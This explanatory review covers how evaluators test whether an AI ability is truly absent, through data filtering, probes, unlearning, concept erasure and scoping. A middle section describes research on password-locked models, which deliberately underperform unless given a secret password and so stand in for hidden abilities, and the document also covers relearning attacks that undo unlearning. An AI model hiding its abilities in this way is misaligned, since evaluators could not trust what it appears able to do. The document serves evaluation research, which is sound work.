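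On that second version, the strong filter reduced the model to guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing, perhaps by using test-taking tricks that still work on the remaining questions or knowledge from biology material the filters allowed. Unfamiliarity with exams does not explain the drop, because extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about 2 points each, so the gap between them barely changed.

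Filtering did not clearly harm general ability. But the unfiltered model was weak in biology, scoring only 11 points above guessing on the second version. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can prevent a modest amount of knowledge from forming, but not how well it would work on a much stronger model.

### What further training and open books reveal

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity whenever the unwanted subject comes up. They then trained all the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is what we would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still there and filtering prevents it from forming.

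O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on papers about the withheld subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of these models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the speed of relearning can depend on how a model's weights are written as well as on what it has learned, so slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

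The filter kept facts out of the models but left them able to read and apply those facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a paper about the withheld subject. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. Because web search can supply the missing facts, scores from a closed-book exam are a poor guide to what a product with search can do.

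### Other filtered language models

Similar experiments with medicine as a harmless stand-in support the main result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text token by token, so a history article would lose only its medical phrases. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, that fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine.

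Developers may be able to strengthen the effect of filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

Reducing the training data on a subject may achieve much less than removing it entirely. OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but did not do the same for o4-mini, which has similar general ability. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the researchers expected gpt-oss to fall behind in biology, but its scores were in line with its general ability. The two models may differ in many other ways, so this comparison is much less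 controlled than one between models that differ only in the filter. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a filter worked just because the developer applied one.

### A genome model without some viruses

Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version using a set of tests they call BioRiskEval.

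One test used existing laboratory measurements of how well altered viral proteins work. A model with relevant knowledge should assign higher probabilities to the variants that work better. Wei and colleagues compared the model's ranking of the variants with the laboratory ranking using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Evo 2's average was only 0.034, so by this test the filter had worked.

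Wei and colleagues then froze Evo 2 and trained a linear probe on its representations of 5,600 variants and their measured effects. On about 148,500 other variants, the probe reached 0.159, roughly the same as the outputs of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. For a second property of viruses, the best layer gave a correlation of 0.46. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had probably acquired some of the withheld knowledge despite the filter.

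### How much of the score comes from the probe?

As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same probes on Llama 3.1, a language model of about the same size that had not learned from genome sequences. The probes on Evo 2 scored 52.8 percent higher for mutation effects and 77 percent higher for the second property.

| Property | Evo 2's outputs | Probe on Evo 2 | Probe on the text model |
|---|---|---|---|
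| Effects of mutations | 0.034 | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Second property | not tested | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

A text model that has learned almost nothing about genomes can reach more than half of each score. It still turns a string of letters into numbers, and a probe can learn from these which strings resemble each other. Evo 2's lead over the text model is therefore better evidence of what Evo 2 learned, and for mutation effects that lead is less than 0.06. Even the full correlation of 0.159 is small, because it means one ranking accounts for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in the other (0.159 squared). Wei and colleagues call the correlation for mutation effects "modest" and do not think it makes the model readily usable for harm.

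The probe also trained on 400 labelled variants of each protein in the test, so it could learn from the labels which parts of that protein tolerate change. This makes its score hard to compare with those of Evo 2's and ESM 2's outputs, which didn't use the labels. A probe trained on ESM 2 with the same labels might have scored much higher than the 0.159 from ESM 2's outputs, in which case the filter would have kept a good deal of information out of Evo 2's representations.

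Further training on the withheld viruses raised the correlation for Evo 2's outputs from 0.034 to 0.164 but hardly changed the probe's score. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations already contained the knowledge. However, the probe's score would also hardly change if it depended mostly on the labels.

The result for the second property is larger, but it comes from a probe trained on only 37 examples, all from one kind of virus. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit 37 examples perfectly whatever the representations contain, and another random choice of 37 might give a noticeably different score. If the 332 test cases were independent, the true correlation would be between about 0.37 and 0.54, counting only the uncertainty from testing. That range is clearly above the text model's 0.26, but closely related viruses are not independent, so the real uncertainty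 is larger.

Wei and colleagues also reported only the score from the best layer for this property, which tends to favor a layer that did well by chance. They did the same for the text model, which has the same number of layers, so the selection probably inflated both scores more than it inflated the gap between them. For mutation effects, they avoided this problem by using separate data to choose the layer.

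Four further controls would make the finding much easier to interpret:

- **An untrained copy of Evo 2**, as in the tests on chest X-rays, and a simple predictor that sees only which letters changed and where.
- **New proteins** for testing the probe, just as a dialect probe needs testing on new writers.
- **Repeated draws** of the 37 examples, with separate data for choosing the layer.
- **An unfiltered twin**, identical to Evo 2 except that its training data include the withheld viruses. The difference between the twins would measure what the filter achieved.

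### Protein models with an unfiltered twin

Nobody has published such a comparison for Evo 2, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made one using smaller models trained on protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

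At the largest model size, filtering lowered the correlation between the model's outputs and measured mutation effects by an average of 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins. Scores on other proteins stayed almost the same. The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal values to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering reduced the accuracy of these probes on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points at the largest size. Testing outputs alone could not have established that filtering also changed what a probe could read from the models' internal values.

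Most of the losses came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. For mutation effects, it was the only family in which the researchers could be confident of any loss. They trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes may be due to chance. Further training on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance at every size, using less than $80 of computing time.

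### Facts and shared regularities

The language models and the genome model may differ because of what the researchers withheld. A model that has never read the date of a battle cannot work it out from the dates of other battles. But the effect of a mutation on a viral protein depends partly on chemistry that all proteins share, so a model can learn something about it from permitted data.

Maiwald and colleagues provide some direct evidence that an ability can partly form without the relevant training data. Their largest unfiltered models were much better than their smallest at predicting mutation effects in viral proteins. The filtered models, which were not trained on viral proteins, achieved 36 percent of that improvement with scale, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. Filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a viral protein holds together, which depends mainly on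 physics, than to predictions of how well the virus does. After further training on mutation experiments with only non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

Rathi and Radford's probe results also fit this explanation. A linear probe could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one, especially when the models were larger. But probes on the filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model's representations separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model can do that without medical knowledge, but distinguishing two branches of medicine requires some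 knowledge of what they contain.

There is also evidence against the idea that facts are always easier to withhold than regularities. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained with and without the text that supports particular facts, such as passages that mention both of the people or things involved. Removing this text lowered accuracy on the facts by only 3.7 points for models trained on web pages and 3.2 points for those trained on Wikipedia. Removing examples of a linguistic pattern had a much larger effect on that pattern. The drop for facts may have been small because the models learned few of them even without filtering.

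The two main studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues judged their models by their answers, while Wei and colleagues' case against filtering rests largely on probes. Evo 2's outputs showed about as little knowledge as those of the filtered language models. A fairer comparison would be to train a probe on the language models to separate correct from incorrect answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did for ordinary facts. If that probe did no better than one on an untrained network, the claim that the knowledge never formed would be much stronger.

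Filtering training data may work least well against general tendencies, such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them produce it. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents that a filter can find, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request.

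### Working out what the filter removed

A filter can remove every statement of a fact from the training data and still leave enough evidence to infer it. If a collection of texts omits a town's location but gives its distance from dozens of known cities, a reader with a map can find the town. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make such inferences from evidence scattered across many training examples.

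Researchers fine-tuned models on five tasks whose examples implied hidden information without stating it. After fine-tuning, the models could state that information and use it in new tasks without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases, they could do this even though they failed when given the training examples in a prompt. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it sees later. It also cites experiments in which models correctly described behaviour they had learned only from examples. Taken together, these studies show that it is unsafe to assume a model lacks a fact just because no document in its training data states it.

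The experiments by Treutlein and colleagues are weaker evidence that filtered models will recover hazardous knowledge. Their training sets were built around the hidden information, while the hints a filter leaves behind would be a tiny part of a huge collection and might not be enough to determine the answer. Treutlein and colleagues also say that more realistic tests are needed. A simpler risk is that a filter misses short fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional phrases quoted in them.

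Better inference in larger models is compatible with the finding, by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, that filtering becomes more effective with size, because both studies measured how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one of the same size. In the protein experiments, the filtered models also improved as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still perform better on the withheld subject than a smaller filtered model. For someone worried about misuse, what the filtered model can do matters more than the size of that gap.

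### What to measure besides outputs

An evaluator should start by training or obtaining an unfiltered twin, at least at a small scale, and probing both models in the same way. Let F be the probe's score on the filtered model, U its score on the twin, and C its score on a control such as an untrained network. The share of the readable information that survives filtering is then

(F − C) / (U − C).

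For mutation effects, a probe on the filtered Evo 2 model scores 0.159 (F), and the text model gives a rough baseline of 0.10 (C). If a probe on an unfiltered twin scored 0.17, about 84 percent of the twin's score above baseline would have survived filtering, and the filter would have changed the representations very little. If the twin scored 0.40, only about 20 percent would have survived. The published results are compatible with either score.

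The evaluator should also test the model with the withheld information in its prompt. If it then answers as well as an otherwise identical model trained on that information, the developer needs some control over what the model can look up.

Further training on unrelated text can expose hidden knowledge, as it did with circuit breaking. Results from training on the withheld subject are harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the subject for the first time. At a minimum, the evaluator should try several training methods and run each on the twin as well.

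Finally, the evaluator should examine the data that passed the filter. She could sort exam questions by whether the remaining text states the answer, only implies it, or contains no useful evidence. Correct answers in the first group suggest that the filter let relevant text through, and the developer can tighten it. Correct answers in the second group suggest that the model is combining hints, so removing more documents that mention the subject by name may not help. If the model beats guessing in the third group, the exam probably contains shortcuts, or the search of the remaining text missed something.

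## When further training brings out an ability, was it already there?

Suppose a language model solves 10 percent of the problems on a programming test, and 60 percent after fine-tuning on 300 worked solutions. The higher score alone doesn't show whether the fine-tuning taught the model to program or brought out an ability it already had. The model might have had the ability but not shown it because, for example, earlier training had led it to imitate beginners' code.

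An evaluator could check whether the ability was already there by training an otherwise identical model known to lack it and counting how many more examples that model needs to learn it. Such models are expensive to train and rarely exist, so some researchers hide an ability in a model and test which methods find it. Others look for measurements that differ depending on whether training reveals an ability or teaches it.

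### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues made *password-locked models*, which do a task well when the prompt contains a secret password and badly when it doesn't. For most tasks, they made them in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a strong model to do the task well, and collect its answers.
2. Train a much smaller model to imitate those answers, and collect its mostly poor attempts.
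3. Train the strong model to give the good answers when the password is present and the poor ones when it is absent.

They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. The four main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters.

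On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. The multiple-choice exam required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on reference explanations of code errors never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well. Demonstrations from the strong model itself brought performance close to the full level on every task. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often remained far below their real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested its Claude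 3 model for dangerous abilities using demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so that test may have underestimated what Claude 3 could do.

Fine-tuning on problems from one area of mathematics restored performance in the other areas as fully as fine-tuning on all of them. This usually held even when each area had its own password. However, fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to restore the locked abilities.

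If nobody can supply good demonstrations but someone can recognise a correct answer, reinforcement learning may work. The model makes many attempts, and training favours the successful ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors, provided the locked model sometimes got an answer right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a small model that almost never found a solution, so training had few successful attempts to favour.

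### When prompting and steering fail

Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities more thoroughly by using circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. A password again revealed the ability. They then compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on these models and on ordinary password-locked ones.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who tried only prompts would have missed their ability to write code. Combining techniques seemed to improve the results, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

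### How well planted abilities stand in for natural ones

Every model in these experiments had the planted ability. The experiments therefore test whether a method can find an ability that is there, but not how often the same method would produce a good score in a model that had lacked the ability beforehand.

Abilities hidden by password-locking may be unusually easy to find. A password-locked model only has to learn a simple rule about when to perform badly, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong models on the task before locking them, which probably made the ability easier to recover. The poor answers came from a model trained to imitate good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point it might not have elsewhere.

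Another concern is that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning may be easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks that apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some networks first learned all 32 functions and were then locked so that half of the functions had no effect without the password. Networks that learned the locked behaviour from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still not many.

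This supports the main finding, but only in a toy task. Bringing out a natural hidden ability probably takes more than one demonstration, though one was often enough for planted abilities.

### How small a change is enough?

An evaluator can also limit how much of the model fine-tuning changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. Performance rose with the number of trained parameters along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, across several model families and sizes.

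Changing only 100 parameters can teach a model very little. At 32 bits each, they can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is too little to hold a knowledge of chemistry, so the adjustment must be using knowledge stored elsewhere in the network.

This argument is weaker for simple skills and larger adjustments. A rule for adding long numbers fits easily into 400 bytes, and 10,000 parameters could in principle hold as much text as a long essay. The number of parameters also measures only how much information training could add, and training rarely adds that much.

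### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model absorbs with *excess description length* (EDL). Suppose training uses n examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ. Then

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights just before it trains on example i. The loss ℓ, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer at that point. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

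The sum is the code length that Voita and Titov used for probes, applied here to the whole model. The subtraction removes whatever is still unpredictable after training, leaving only the information that helps with new examples. Random answers are as unpredictable after training as before, so EDL is close to zero however long the training runs.

A small example combining two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models shows how the measure separates the two cases. Every answer is one of eight symbols, so encoding an answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits if the model guesses blindly.

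Suppose a model can already apply eight different rules but has no information about which one the examiner wants. For any input, the eight rules give eight different answers. The first correct answer takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule. Every later answer takes no bits, so EDL is 3 bits after one example and stays at 3 bits after a thousand.

**An ability that training must teach.** Another model has to learn 100 unrelated facts. Each example is about a randomly chosen fact, and seeing a fact once is enough to learn it. Example i costs 3 bits if its fact has not come up before, which has probability 0.99ⁱ⁻¹. After n examples, a test question is about an unseen fact with probability 0.99ⁿ. On average,

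EDL = 300 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − 3n × 0.99ⁿ.

| Training examples | Eight rules: total bits | Bits per example | 100 facts: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 180 | 3 | 0.02 | 162 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

The number of bits per example falls from the start if the model already has the ability. If training has to teach it, the number first rises, because a model trained on only a few facts still does poorly on most test questions. The number peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact, then falls as the examples repeat what the model has learned.

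The total can mislead if training stops early. After 10 examples, the second model has absorbed fewer bits than the first, but it still has to guess on about 90 percent of test questions. Evaluators should compare totals at equal performance, or vary the number of examples and see whether the bits per example rise or only fall.

*Bits That Count* reports the same contrast in real language models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled whether the ability was there. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring EDL on a task that needed it. Donoway and colleagues report that the task then showed the pattern of eliciting instead of teaching,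 and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

Models quickly learn the expected form of an answer, such as beginning with "The answer is", and in EDL this can look like learning the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, because a model that learns slowly predicts the training data poorly for longer, which raises EDL. If a developer has made a model's weights hard to fine-tune, an ability the model already had could therefore look like one it learned in training.

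Rare abilities are also easy to overlook. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1 percent of test questions contributes only about 0.01 bits per question on average, so an evaluator worried about a specific dangerous skill should measure EDL on that skill alone.

### Facts that return without being retaught

Testing for a hidden fact is in some ways easier than testing for a hidden skill, because many facts cannot be worked out from others. This has been especially useful in research on *unlearning*, training a finished model to lose chosen knowledge. Researchers often test unlearning by retraining the model on the removed facts and seeing how quickly it recovers them. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining is much more effective with the forgotten examples themselves than with indirect substitutes, so some of the recovery may be ordinary learning.

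Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem:

1. Choose facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model can now answer questions about the last fifth, the retraining cannot have taught it those answers. The facts must have been in the weights throughout.

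Deeb and Roger also define complete removal of a fact as zero mutual information between the model's weights and the fact. For example, if a model has completely lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should differ only by chance from what they would have been had the year been 1949.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One trains the model to make the chosen text less likely, one disturbs its internal activity on the chosen subject, and one trains it on wrong answers. The facts were dates of events in the twentieth century, general exam questions, and questions related to hazardous knowledge. Each fifth held 157 questions. They reported

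recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

measured on the last fifth. It was at least 88 percent for every method that left other knowledge mostly intact.

This ratio somewhat overstates how much survived, because guessing on four-choice questions gives 25 percent accuracy. If the original model scored 60 percent, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 42 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 52.8 percent, so the model would still have 79 percent of the original's lead over guessing.

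Results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years for made-up people and then applied three unlearning methods. Two of them had recovery rates below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, which confirms that learning some birth years does not help with others. The two methods may therefore have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. If they are right, tests on invented facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

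Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* by retraining on unrelated data. Performance returned almost to its level before unlearning, even though the model could hardly have learned the missing facts from that data.

A failure to recover facts is less informative. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case of this kind by training a model to hide the birth years of certain people but not others. Retraining quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35 to 83 percent. The test therefore worked on one deliberately selective form of hiding, though natural cases may be harder.

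The test also doesn't work for skills. Someone who practises on half of a set of programming problems gets better at the other half, so a skill that appears on unseen problems may have been newly learned.

### Unlearning that resists retraining

Newer methods do much better on the held-out-facts test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues studied why older ones fail in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). They measured the directions in which a model's representations vary across the text to be forgotten. A few directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changes those. Retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change, because so many examples share these directions. Changes along the minor directions lasted longer.

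Their method leaves the main directions out when it calculates what to unlearn. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes the main directions from each training update. The table gives percent accuracy on questions related to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The "Breaking" method pushes some of the model's internal values away from their original direction.

| Model | General exam | Removed facts, before retraining | Held-out removed facts, after retraining |
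|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU, an older method | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Breaking, minor directions | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Breaking with CIR, minor directions | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

After retraining, the model treated with RMU regained 91 percent of the original model's above-chance performance. The model treated with the best combination of methods regained only 20 percent, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since concentrating on minor directions did little by itself.

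These results do not establish that the facts are gone. In Xiao and colleagues' own theory, retraining reverses changes along minor directions very slowly. Information could still be in the weights in a form that this kind of retraining does not recover, a limitation that Deeb and Roger acknowledge in their test.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides separate evidence of lasting removal. The researchers made a model unlearn facts on five topics, retrained it on two of them, and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Sixty questions give only a rough estimate, but if unlearning had only suppressed the facts, the model would probably have recovered more of them.

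Scores before retraining are a poor way to choose between unlearning methods. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining tended to allow the most recovery after it. One model treated with RMU scored close to chance on the removed subject, then regained 27.8 percentage points with retraining. Another method seemed to have severely damaged the same model, cutting its accuracy on general questions to 26.3 percent, but retraining raised that to 54.5 percent and restored 16.5 points on the removed subject.

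### Erased pictures

Developers of image generators also remove concepts, for example to stop a model from drawing a certain object or copying an artist's style. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) examined two common methods, one that edits the parts of the model that connect words to image content and one that fine-tunes the model away from the concept. Light fine-tuning afterward often brought the erased concepts back in convincing detail. Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without fully eliminating them.

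A likely cause, they suggest, is that the erasure methods aim to stop a model from drawing a concept in response to a particular set of prompts. A method can do this without removing what the model has learned about how the concept looks.

However, their evidence does not separate revealing an ability from teaching it as cleanly as the held-out-facts test does. One of their two ways of restoring a concept uses a few pictures of it, and people usually use the same technique to teach image generators new concepts. Some of what returns might therefore be newly learned. As a control, researchers could use the same pictures to train a generator that had never learned the concept, which would show how much the pictures can teach. They could also erase several unrelated concepts, retrain on some and check whether the others return.

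### Models that refuse to leave their subject

A company may want a customer-service model to answer questions about its products and refuse everything else. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this *scoping* and show that it can work well. They gave examples of permitted and off-topic requests to models from three families, then tested the models on new requests, including types absent from training.

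Instructions alone did not reliably keep models on topic. Among models allowed to do only certain classification and writing tasks, those given only instructions refused 70 percent of off-topic requests of the types used in training and 42 percent of other types. Those trained with circuit breaking refused 100 percent and 79 percent. For models restricted to mathematics and programming, circuit breaking raised refusals of types not used in training from 28 to 96 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when Yunis and colleagues had a wide variety of off-topic examples, but circuit breaking was better when they had only a few kinds.

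These are the right measurements for a company that wants a chatbot to stay on topic. But they are weak evidence of what the model could do after an adjustment, because a model that refuses to write a poem may still be able to write one.

One method in the study leaves the language model frozen and trains a small classifier on its representations to decide whether to accept each request. The classifier was good at recognising off-topic requests, although it sometimes rejected permitted ones. The language model keeps all its abilities, as it would behind the perfect output filter that Harding and Sharadin describe.

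The other trained methods change the weights, so they might weaken some abilities. An evaluator could check this by fine-tuning the scoped model on a few harmless off-topic tasks and testing it on different ones. For comparison, the evaluator could run the same training on the original model and on one that never had those abilities.

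## How much does a failed search for an ability prove?

When developers claim that a model can do only one job, their evidence is usually a search that found nothing. For example, a probe for dialect scored 51 percent on the sentiment classifier, or a filtered language model failed an exam on the withheld subject. The ability may be absent, but it is also possible that the test was too weak to find it, that the sample was too small to tell a slight ability from luck, or that the auditor never looked for the property that matters. The auditor has to rule out these other explanations before the result supports the claim.

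### What a score of 51 percent rules out

Sample size is the easiest problem to check. Suppose a probe labels the dialect of 1,000 tweets, half in each dialect, and gets 51 percent right. If p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of independent test items, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the probe scores 51 percent on 1,000 tweets, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49/1,000) = 0.031, so the interval runs from about 48 to 54 percent. With 10,000 tweets, it runs from about 50 to 52 percent. The same score would then be weak evidence that dialect leaks, but good evidence that this probe cannot do much better than 52 percent.

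Small tests also miss real leaks. If the probe's true accuracy is 52 percent, a test with 1,000 tweets has only a 24 percent chance of giving a score significantly above 50 percent. It takes about 4,900 tweets to raise that chance to 80 percent.

These figures assume the tweets are independent. Suppose 50 people wrote 20 tweets each, and the probe's successes on two tweets by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The test is then only as informative as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345 independent tweets, and the margin grows to 5.3 points.

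An average can also hide a serious leak that affects few people. A probe that always recognises the dialect in 2 percent of tweets and guesses on the rest has an average accuracy of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. The auditor can look for such a leak by checking the probe's most confident answers separately. If the 20 most confident answers out of 1,000 are all correct, luck is a poor explanation, because 20 coin tosses all come up heads about once in a million tries.

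If a model fails all n independent attempts at a pass-or-fail task, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, someone who makes 500 attempts and can recognise a correct answer has a 99 percent chance of getting one.

A larger test set makes the measurement more precise, but it does not make the probe stronger. To strengthen the probe, the auditor needs more training examples or a better design. If accuracy was still rising when she stopped adding training examples, she stopped too early.

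### When one adversary's failure covers all the others

Even a precise score describes only the probe that the auditor trained. Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, worked out when one probe's failure also limits every other predictor. Their auditor uses n examples and a network with k neurons in a single hidden layer to predict an attribute coded as +1 or −1. Let L̂ be the lowest average squared error that such a network can reach on the examples, and let L be the lowest that any predictor could reach on the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

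L̂ − L ≤ C₀ √(log(1/δ)/2n) + C₁/k + C₂/√k.

The first term accounts for chance variation in the sample, and the other two account for the network's limited size. If the right-hand side is small and the auditor's error is large, every other predictor must have a large error too.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The representations of both groups must cover the same bounded region, and their relative frequency must vary smoothly across it. A developer can arrange this by adding a little noise to the representations and cutting off extreme values.
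- The auditor must find the best-fitting network of the chosen size, which is infeasible to guarantee in general.
- The network must not be too large for the sample. With at least twice as many neurons as examples, it can memorise every label, so L̂ is zero and the bound is useless.
- The constants C₀, C₁ and C₂ must be small. They depend on the size of the region and on the "Barron constant" of the ideal predictor, which is large if that predictor's answer fluctuates rapidly from place to place.

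An auditor of a real network does not know the Barron constant, because it depends on the unknown distribution of each group's representations. Diaz and colleagues calculated it for an artificial case in which the representation is a single number drawn from one of two bell curves, centred on μ and −μ. With 1,000 neurons and 100,000 examples, the guaranteed lower bound on any predictor's error was 89 to 97 percent of their own network's error.

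This guarantee is loose. If every predictor has a squared error of at least L, none can be right more than a fraction ½ + ½√(1 − L) of the time. For μ = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum error is about 0.88, which still allows an accuracy of 67 percent, although the best possible predictor is right only 54 percent of the time.

### Certificates for every later classifier

The problem is much easier if a representation can take only a few values, because the best predictor is then a lookup table. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses this to certify fairness. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells by their records and gives everyone in a cell the same representation.

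Let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the shares of two groups that fall into cell i. The best adversary looks at each cell and guesses the group with the larger share there. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is

A = ½ Σᵢ max(p₀(i), p₁(i)).

For any classifier that uses the representation, the rates of "yes" answers for the two groups can differ by at most 2A − 1. If three cells hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the women and 40, 30 and 30 percent of the men, then A = ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55, so the gap can be at most 10 percentage points.

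The developer has to estimate the shares from a sample. FARE calculates upper confidence limits for each cell and for the average over cells, and combines them into a certificate that holds with 95 percent confidence. The certificate requires independent examples from the population on which people will use the representations, and those examples must not have been used to train the encoder. It covers any later classifier, regardless of size, including one designed to discriminate.

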